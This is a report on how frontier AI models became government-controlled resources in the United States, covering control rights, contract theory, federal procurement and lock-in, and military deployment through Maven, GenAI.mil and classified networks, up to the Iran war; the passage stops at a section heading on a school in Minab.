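# How deployed AI systems become state-managed and geopolitical resources

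## What changes when an AI system becomes part of an institution?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the strongest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Private companies build nearly all of them and sell access to them commercially, so governments began mainly as buyers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a Stanford estimate that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. The review also reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024.

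By mid-2026, the US government was buying AI systems and had also set out a scheme for seeing new models before their release and helping to choose their first users. In June it issued an export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a shift from commercial software to strategic national assets. That label is broad. A state may gain the power to delay a model without gaining any say over what customers do with it, and a company may lose the right to choose its customers but keep its profits and code. It is more precise to ask who holds each control right, meaning each specific power over a system.

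### From the weights to the user

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers the model learns. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Most customers never receive the weights. They use hosted access, which means they send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface (API), while the model runs in a data centre owned by the developer or a cloud company. A developer can offer the same model in more than one way. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of the generative-AI supply chain, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI offered both through a web application on its own servers and as a download.

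Other companies are often involved between the data centre and the office worker. In a 2024 memorandum that has since been withdrawn, the White House budget office (OMB) listed model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers as separate kinds of supplier. An integrator builds the model into a larger product, and a reseller supplies it under a contract the customer may already have.

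Several parties control how an institution uses an AI model, and a government that wants to influence that use can put pressure on any of them. The developer can alter the model, filter requests or close an account. The cloud operator controls the machines, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats such operators as intermediaries that can verify customers' identities, keep records and measure how much computing each customer uses. The integrator, which builds the model into a product, decides which of the model's functions to include. The customer's managers decide which employees may use it and for what purposes.

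*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that a developer's rights depend on who holds the contract with the agency, what kind of agreement it is and how the model reaches the end user. A developer that sells directly to the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model is part of another contractor's platform. In the second case, the developer's restrictions may appear only in its private agreement with that contractor.

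Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, remove most of these points of intervention. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open and observes that downloadable models suit outside research better but make misuse hard to track, since users can disable the safety filters. Publication is also irreversible in practice. Stability AI had planned to let people use Stable Diffusion on its servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that when weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside. Hardware remains a point of intervention. Large models need machines that few people own, so many users of open-weight models still rent them from providers, who can refuse service.

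### Using, depending, being governed

At first, an organisation simply uses an AI system as a tool, and may barely notice the decision to adopt it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, acquired maintenance-tracking software, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the vendor had added a chatbot no one had requested. At this stage, staff can ignore the chatbot if it disappoints them.

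An organisation begins to depend on an AI system when it arranges its work around the system. Staff learn how the system behaves, other software comes to rely on its output, and the people who did the task by hand move to other jobs. Leaving becomes harder and more expensive, even if the contract looks the same. Lock-in occurs when leaving is so difficult that the organisation stays even on worse terms.

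Later, rules begin to treat the system as something the institution must be able to rely on. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes draft federal procurement rules that followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights of lawful use. The government would have little need for such rights if it could quickly replace the product. These rules may also bind people who never depended on the system, including other customers, foreign users and rival developers.

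### Six control rights

Most of what companies and governments dispute falls under six control rights. The table shows who held each right over a typical hosted commercial model in 2023, and what happens to that right when the weights are public.

| Control right | Hosted model, 2023 | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permitted uses | Developer, through its usage policy | Developer can write a licence but can hardly enforce it |
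| Changing or withdrawing the system | Developer | Each holder changes its own copy; nobody can recall them all |
| Timing its release | Developer | Spent |
| Choosing its users | Developer, and resellers within its terms | Nobody |
| Inspecting it | Developer in full; outsiders mostly by sending queries | Anyone with the hardware and the skill |
| Owning it | Developer and its investors | Developer may keep legal title, but others hold working copies |

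A usage policy, in the first row, is the developer's own set of rules on what customers may do with its model. The middle column rests largely on Solaiman, who examined systems released from 2018 to 2022 and wrote in February 2023 that release was "largely determined by the organizations developing systems". OpenAI, for example, had full discretion over the release of GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 it released the model in four sizes over nine months, on its own schedule, while it studied possible harms with partners it chose. General law applied to developers then as it does to any firm, but for a typical model no government held any of the six rights.

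Developers valued hosted access partly because it let them enforce their policies, monitor use and revoke access through one controlled interface. The usual term for this is structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. The same interface makes these powers easier for a state to take over. A government that can direct the developer can reach every hosted customer at once, but it would have to pursue the holders of downloaded copies one by one.

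### When the contract has no answer

Much of the conflict between developers and governments concerns uses that nobody thought of when they signed the contract. Because a contract covering every eventuality would cost too much to write, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights. In the paper's example, a publisher has contracted with a printer for a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run. The owner of the press decides whether to print it, because the contract has no clause on extra runs.

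The formal model has two dates. At date 0 the parties sign a contract, and each then makes an investment, *a*₁ or *a*₂, specific to their relationship. At date 1 circumstances are clear, and someone must make the decisions *q*₁ and *q*₂ that the contract could not specify. Party *i* receives a benefit *B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)], where φᵢ is the effect of both decisions on that party. The owner of each asset chooses its *q*, though the parties may bargain first. If bargaining is free and both sides know the facts, they reach the efficient decision regardless of who owns each asset. Ownership determines how they divide the gain, and the expected division determines how much each is willing to invest at date 0.

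Suppose a housing agency pays for hosted access to a model that summarises building inspections. Two years later it wants the model to rank households for fraud checks, a lawful use that neither the contract nor the usage policy mentions. The new use is worth $10 million to the agency and would cost the developer $2 million in extra support and damaged reputation, so the joint gain is $8 million. Because the developer runs the servers, it can refuse unless the agency pays for permission. If they split the gain evenly, the agency pays $6 million and each side ends up $4 million better off. Suppose instead that the agency holds the residual right to decide on such uses, either because it holds the weights or because the contract has an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose. The agency then goes ahead without asking, gains the full $10 million and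 leaves the developer with the $2 million cost.

The total is the same in both cases, but the incentives to invest beforehand differ. If the agency had to spend $5 million reorganising its records to make the ranking possible, it would do so only if it held the right, because it would gain $10 million with the right and only $4 million without it. Without the right, it would never start the project, even though the project would be worthwhile for the two parties together. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) calls this the hold-up problem and explains it with a power plant built beside a coal mine. Once the plant is built, the mine's owner can charge a high price for cleaner coal that the contract failed to specify. A plant owner who foresees this may build at an equal distance from several mines, even at a higher transport cost, or may buy the mine. An agency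 that keeps several AI suppliers is doing the equivalent of building between several mines. Buying the mine also has a drawback, in Hart's account, because a mine manager who needs the new owner's permission has less reason to look for improvements. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose control over every unforeseen use has less reason to build for government.

Gaps like these are common. GAO looked closely at 13 AI acquisitions and found two such gaps at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In one case, officials who used AI to assess disaster damage could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained the data rights when they awarded the contract. In the other, officials on a hazard-planning project used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Agencies also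 told GAO that they often buy AI as a service. This form of purchase leaves the working system, and much of the residual control, with the supplier.

Who should decide in the gap is a harder question. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the provider knows the model, its tests and its dangerous capabilities best, but is badly placed to judge a particular action in a particular organisation. Both claims seem right, and they favour different parties for different decisions. The developer should handle a hidden flaw in the model, while the agency, and whoever holds it to account, should decide whether ranking households is fair to tenants.

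The theory also fits governments imperfectly. It assumes that everything has a price, but a developer may refuse some uses on principle and an army may refuse to ask permission. The parties are also unequal. Tillipman notes that under federal contracts the government can end an agreement for its own convenience and direct changes to it, powers that no private customer has by default. Grossman and Hart allow for this, because their owner keeps all rights except those given away and those that the government or someone else has taken by force.

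### Four roles of the state

A state can hold control rights in four capacities. As a *customer*, it bargains mostly over permitted uses. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that usage restrictions are extremely common and that a buyer who dislikes them can look for another supplier.

As a *gatekeeper*, the state decides, or helps to decide, when a model is released and who receives it. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may select those partners together with officials. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, but accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In a July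 report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which companies got access. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases.

A *regulator* works through general rules that apply to every firm in a class. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives its AI Office powers to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 paper from the British defence think-tank RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the American order, whose threshold for deciding which models count is classified. Companies will find it hard to plan around a threshold they cannot read, whereas they can challenge a published rule in advance.

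An *owner* holds the residual rights themselves. RUSI reports that President Trump and other officials have favoured government stakes in AI companies, after the US government took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A stake of that size would give the government income and some votes, but not ownership in Grossman and Hart's sense, because the board and the shareholders as a group would keep the power to decide.

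One government can play several of these roles towards the same company, and its power in one role strengthens it in the others. For example, a developer that hopes for defence contracts has a reason to accept a voluntary review, and one already in trouble with the Pentagon is poorly placed to decline.

### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
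- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds that order.
- **July–August 2025:** The Pentagon signs agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies; GSA reports government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
- **27 February 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on early government access to frontier models.
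- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September; it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.
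- **29 September 2026:** Six AI companies join Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

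## How do AI systems become hard to replace in companies and civilian agencies?

### How far adoption has gone

Survey estimates of AI use in the United States range from about 17 to 41 percent, mostly because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent on the weighted measure. The weighted figure is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI somewhere in the business, whether or not those workers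 use it themselves. Dror Poleg, who charts the Census data on a public dashboard, puts use in August 2026 at roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest.

Individuals report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI at work at about 41 percent in November 2025. People can report using AI at work even when their employer hasn't bought any.

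Part of the apparent growth in AI adoption among firms comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Allen finds that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, when the older question was still in use, so the rise was real, though its recent size is uncertain.

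Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases", but growth in these inventories is a poor measure of adoption, partly because they include planned projects and pilots as well as working tools. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 use cases for 2025, up 69 percent in a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 105 percent because it starts from a lower count for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting rules, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Among projects whose status agencies reported, Brookings found that nearly 60 percent were still in the pilot or pre-deployment stage.

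The inventories are also weakest on the tools that most employees use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify that they used ordinary commercial AI products instead of listing each use, unless the use was high-impact. A better source on the spread of chatbots is Eric Ueland, an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, who said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

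A handful of companies supply these tools. GSA's federal purchasing page, *Buy SI* (the agency now writes "super intelligence" for AI), lists general-purpose assistants from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. OpenAI claims over a million users across federal, state and local government, while Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts its figure at about 500 government organisations. These figures can't be used to work out market shares because OpenAI counts people and Anthropic counts organisations. Buyers are concentrated too. Brookings found that five large agencies accounted for over half of all reported uses.

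### From guidance to daily work

Civilian agencies reached this point in steps, each of which made the next easier. OMB began in 2025 by pressing agencies to adopt commercial systems faster, in two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Brookings notes that the administration kept the Biden-era chief AI officers and inventories but narrowed the category that requires the strictest checks. That category now covers "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision. Such uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 inventory.

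GSA then made AI tools nearly free for agencies. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates one set of terms for the whole government instead of leaving each agency to bargain alone. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to agencies at $1 each for a year, according to Government Executive (2025). Anthropic offered its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1, and Google offered Gemini at 47 cents per agency. Ask Sage, a rival AI platform, filed a protest against the agreements, arguing that commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025). By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, and a GSA official said these had made AI available to about 3.4 million people. Many of those people may rarely use it.

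Security approval came next. A cloud service normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's common security programme for cloud products, and each agency that uses the service must also grant its own authority to operate. These reviews slow new suppliers. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) describes a priority route for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely, with the first three authorisations due in January 2026.

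GSA also built a shared platform, USAi, where agencies could try several companies' models before choosing one. It was free at its launch in August 2025. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year.

In the last step, AI systems became part of ordinary work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its whole workforce access to Claude in December 2025, a couple of months after doing the same with ChatGPT. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, had already built Claude into Elsa, its internal assistant, and was teaching its reviewers to write instructions for it.

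### When the introductory prices ended

A new agreement replaced OpenAI's $1 offer on 1 October 2026. Agencies now pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, at half the usual price. The agreement runs for 27 months and has no minimum order, according to GSA (2026). Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then switched to a 40 percent discount on tokens, which lasts until January 2029. Google, xAI and Perplexity were still charging less than a dollar per agency in late November, but those offers expire in February and March 2027. USAi has charged a platform fee plus the cost of use since September.

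Per-token pricing makes it easier for an agency to drop a model, because the agency stops paying when it stops using the model. It also makes budgeting harder. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites warnings from two research firms: Gartner says customers struggle to predict such bills, and Forrester says a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

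Federal purchasing rules warn against "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost to win a contract and expects to recover the money later. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had argued in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that the real costs of a promotional price come later and that the agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". The new terms only partly confirm her prediction. Agencies went from paying almost nothing to paying for every request, a large increase for heavy users. But neither company has so far charged agencies like captive customers. Both still sell to government well below their normal prices and require no commitment.

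GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. That figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many would probably have bought far less at $20 or more per user per month.

### Why leaving is hard

Security accreditation is the most formal obstacle to replacing an AI system. An agency that wants a supplier that isn't yet authorised has to wait for a FedRAMP decision and then complete its own review. Accreditation is much less of an obstacle to moving from Claude to ChatGPT, since many agencies have already approved both. It therefore protects established suppliers from newcomers much more than from one another.

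Integration ties an agency to its supplier. A chatbot that only answers questions is easy to replace, but once engineers have connected a model to case files, identity systems and audit logs, they must rebuild and recheck those connections for its successor. Many agencies also lack the staff to do this. Brookings found that, among the 2025 AI uses for which agencies gave details, contractors had worked on 72 percent of those fully deployed and roughly half of those not yet deployed. An agency whose contractor built the connections may have to hire that contractor again to replace them.

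Prompts, the written instructions that users give a model, also lose value when an organization switches models. People refine them by trial and error on one model, and another may respond differently to the same words. When HHS cut off Claude in early 2026, an FDA employee told the news site NOTUS that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts and that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). This is the account of one anonymous employee, who spoke before the replacement had a proper trial.

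The problem is worse for agents, which are models that use other software to carry out a task over many steps, because small differences in the error rate at each step compound. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and every step must succeed. A model whose instructions have been tuned for it might succeed at each step 98 percent of the time and finish about 67 percent of tasks, while a substitute that succeeds 96 percent of the time would finish about 44 percent. The substitute may be just as capable in general but fail more often until someone retunes the instructions.

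Staff habits can make an AI system hard to replace even when the technology does not. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, and said "I would weep" about losing the Claude account that holds her own projects. Managers cannot always undo such habits by closing an account. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

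Bundling AI with office software or cloud services also ties agencies to a provider, for reasons that have little to do with the model. GSA (2025) announced that Google's 47-cent offer built on an earlier agreement that cut the price of Workspace, its office software, by 71 percent for federal agencies. Amazon's cloud business offers civilian agencies up to $1 billion in credits until the end of 2028, some of which cover the cost of moving systems onto its cloud. Once an agency has moved its documents and databases to one provider, that provider's AI services will be the easiest to connect. The tie is looser when a cloud offers several developers' models, because the agency can change models without changing clouds.

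### What a switch might cost

In this example, an agency with 10,000 users pays $25 per user per month, or $250,000 a month, a price within the range that Ask Sage gave. A rival offers an equally good model for 20 percent less, and the agency compares the two over 27 months, the length of OpenAI's new agreement. Everything else is an assumption, including the cost of $80 an hour for staff or contractor time. The first column of costs is for an agency that has used only one supplier. The second is for an agency that already runs several models through a shared platform and pays by use.

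| Cost of moving (all hours assumed) | One supplier | Several models on a shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Security review: 1,500 hours | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Rebuilding connections: 3,200 hours, or 800 with the platform | $256,000 | $64,000 |
| Retesting prompts and agents: 3,000 hours | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Staff relearning: 3 hours each, or 30 minutes with the platform | $2,400,000 | $400,000 |
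| Two more months of paying the old supplier | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$3,516,000** | **$824,000** |

The cheaper model saves $50,000 a month, or $1.35 million over the period. The single-supplier agency would still lose about $2.2 million by switching, and would break even only if the rival charged 52 percent less than the old price. The agency with the shared platform would gain $526,000 by switching, and would break even at a discount of just over 12 percent.

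Staff time makes up two-thirds of the first total but never appears on an invoice. If the single-supplier agency ignored it, the cost of moving would drop to $1.1 million and the switch would look worthwhile. Whether an agency counts as locked in can therefore depend on whether the estimate includes staff time. The assumed three hours per person is also the figure most open to challenge, since many employees use a chatbot for simple drafting and would need no retraining.

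### How strong is the lock-in?

Shared platforms are good evidence that agencies can remain able to change AI suppliers. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, GSA removed the company, a major supplier, from its shared platform, USAi, and from its main purchasing schedule, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted. A court blocked the order in late March, and on 3 April, only weeks after the removal, GSA said it was restoring Anthropic's products.

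Companies can switch models even faster, since most need no government accreditation. A firm that uses a model through an API to sort emails can send the same requests to a competitor after a small change to its code. If it pays by use, it also has no unused subscriptions to abandon, and FedScoop reports that this kind of pricing has rapidly replaced payment per user in the private sector. Switching is harder for firms that have built a model into their own products, because they first have to find every product that relies on it. Goodwin described federal contractors scrambling to learn whether they could still use Anthropic's tools or include them in what they delivered.

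Falling AI prices do not necessarily show that lock-in is weakening. When all suppliers cut their prices, customers have less reason to switch, because they would save less while the work of moving stays the same. If every supplier halved its prices, the 20 percent discount in the example would save $675,000 over 27 months, less than the $824,000 it costs even the well-prepared agency to move. Cheaper models weaken lock-in only when one supplier's price falls well below another's, or when AI tools take over much of the migration work.

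HHS is the most direct test because it had to switch. Soon after Trump's order, the department told staff to stop using Claude, disabled it the same day, and pointed them to ChatGPT and Gemini, which it had already approved. The FDA announced that Gemini would become the main model in Elsa. In a narrow sense, HHS could replace Claude in a day because it already had other suppliers.

Yet the department went back in October, when the $1 offer was about to expire, announcing that it would buy Claude without competition to keep its existing service going. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS called Claude the only tool able to meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence. She also doubted the legal justification because the listed needs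 are fairly general chatbot services. HHS and Anthropic did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

Price cannot explain the decision, since Gemini still cost 47 cents per agency that month. HHS may have wanted to avoid the trouble of switching, as Tillipman suspects. It may also have thought Claude was the better product, like the FDA employee who said there was "no substitute" for it in serious scientific work. These explanations are hard to separate, because a year of practice with one model is part of why it seems better than the others. HHS says it will later hold a competition and sign agreements with several suppliers. The results should show how much of the work now done with Claude HHS officials are willing to move to other suppliers.

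## How did commercial models enter military and intelligence work?

### Project Maven

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to build software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against taking part in "the business of war", and that June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

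Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for intelligence agencies, took on a growing share of the work and built what is now the Maven Smart System. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Maven now covers much more than drone video. It combines satellite images, sensor feeds and intelligence reports on one map, where staff can examine a site, propose it as a target and match it with a weapon. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Palantir integrates the system, and other companies' language models can run inside its software.

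The Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to more than $1 billion the next year. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", an established programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg promised "stable funding" and integration across the whole department.

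Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. If the military has retired those systems, a supplier's withdrawal would do far more damage now than Google's did in 2018.

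NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO's procurement agency completed the purchase on 25 March, about six months after setting out what it needed, and planned to have the system in use within 30 days. NATO did not publish the price. It said the system would use language models and other machine learning for intelligence, targeting and planning. The purchase quickly gave 32 countries a shared tool, but it also made their joint command dependent on a company based in one of those countries.

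### Chatbots for three million people

General-purpose models entered military work by a separate route. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These were prototype agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules so that the military can try new technology. The companies were to develop tools for both combat and office work.

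In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that its model would follow. ChatGPT became available only on 31 August, more than six months later, even though OpenAI had a signed agreement and the network was unclassified. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes months of security testing before the release. xAI's Grok joined the same day as ChatGPT.

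Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Pentagon counted more than a million users within about two months, 1.3 million by May and 1.5 million by June. In September James Mazol, a senior research official, put the total at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel and estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day after that report, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported the higher figure of more than 2 million weekly users from another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so the two officials were probably counting different things. Mazol's estimate of near-daily users is a better guide to dependence than the totals, which include people who tried the platform once.

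### What happens on a classified network

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic is not on the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

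The Pentagon presented the eight agreements as protection against dependence on one vendor, but the companies are not interchangeable. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on the list largely as cloud operators, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection had yet to release a model publicly when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July. The announcement of the agreements gave no prices, and Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and for the tests the Pentagon uses to compare models.

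A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a commercial model used on one cannot run on the developer's usual servers. The developer has to supply a copy of the weights to a data centre approved for secret work, usually one run by a cloud company with security-cleared staff. Every later version has to be delivered the same way and pass the government's checks before anyone can use it, so military users can have an older model than the public has.

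Support is also harder because only staff with security clearances can see the system at work, and most of a developer's employees, including those who investigate misuse, have none. Some companies now place cleared engineers with their customers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Anthropic engineers working with the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate models and make them more secure.

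Models supplied for military and intelligence work may behave differently from the commercial versions. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests about weapons or secret documents, but an analyst studying a bomb-maker's messages needs a model that will read them. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified information. The public cannot test such versions, so published safety results for the commercial models are only a rough guide to them.

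Once the model is running, its developer can see very little of how it is used. In court papers from March 2026, Anthropic said it could not read what military users typed into Claude or switch the model off remotely. In February, OpenAI described more involvement under its own agreement, in which the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety filters, and employees with security clearances take part. Even so, an employee who found a problem could not freely discuss it with colleagues who lacked clearance.

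Classified deployment gives the government some of the control rights in practice, even if the contract leaves them with the developer. The developer has to trust the government to follow any usage policy, and it cannot install a new version on its own. In these respects, its position is closer to that of a company that has published its weights, except that only the government and its contractors can use the deployed copy.

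The government's new control over the models depends on having somewhere to run them. Mazol said that the Pentagon could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing was one of its biggest challenges. He described AI Arsenal, a proposal then before Congress for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

### NSPM-11 and the push for speed

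President Trump turned the push for adoption into a standing order on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work, and it has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
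- **Adaptation:** they are to adjust commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** they are to test systems for reliability and control, and use contracts to stop any company from disabling or changing a system without approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

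The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, issue a classified annex, and plan for more computing capacity. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to change purchasing procedures so that agencies could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Agencies also had until 3 October to begin exchanging data and models across their separate networks and to draw up common testing methods.

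NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The earlier memorandum also called for using AI for national security, but gave more weight to safety and governance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said the Biden memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Small Wars Journal concludes that the new memorandum keeps much of the old language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops several layers of review before deployment.

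The memorandum sets dates for buying and testing, but its ban on unlawful surveillance has no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, dismisses the civil-liberties language as "lip service", which may be too harsh because existing law still applies. Supporters can also argue that slow reviews carry a risk, because they may leave soldiers with worse tools than their opponents. Even so, an official who misses a purchasing deadline is easier to identify than one who has checked a system poorly.

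### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military had used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons.

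Reports conflict on the role language models played. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Grok may also have been involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the government, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit, told a federal court that his AI had helped enable strikes.

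The number of strikes is good evidence of speed but not of military success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think-tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November.

### The school in Minab

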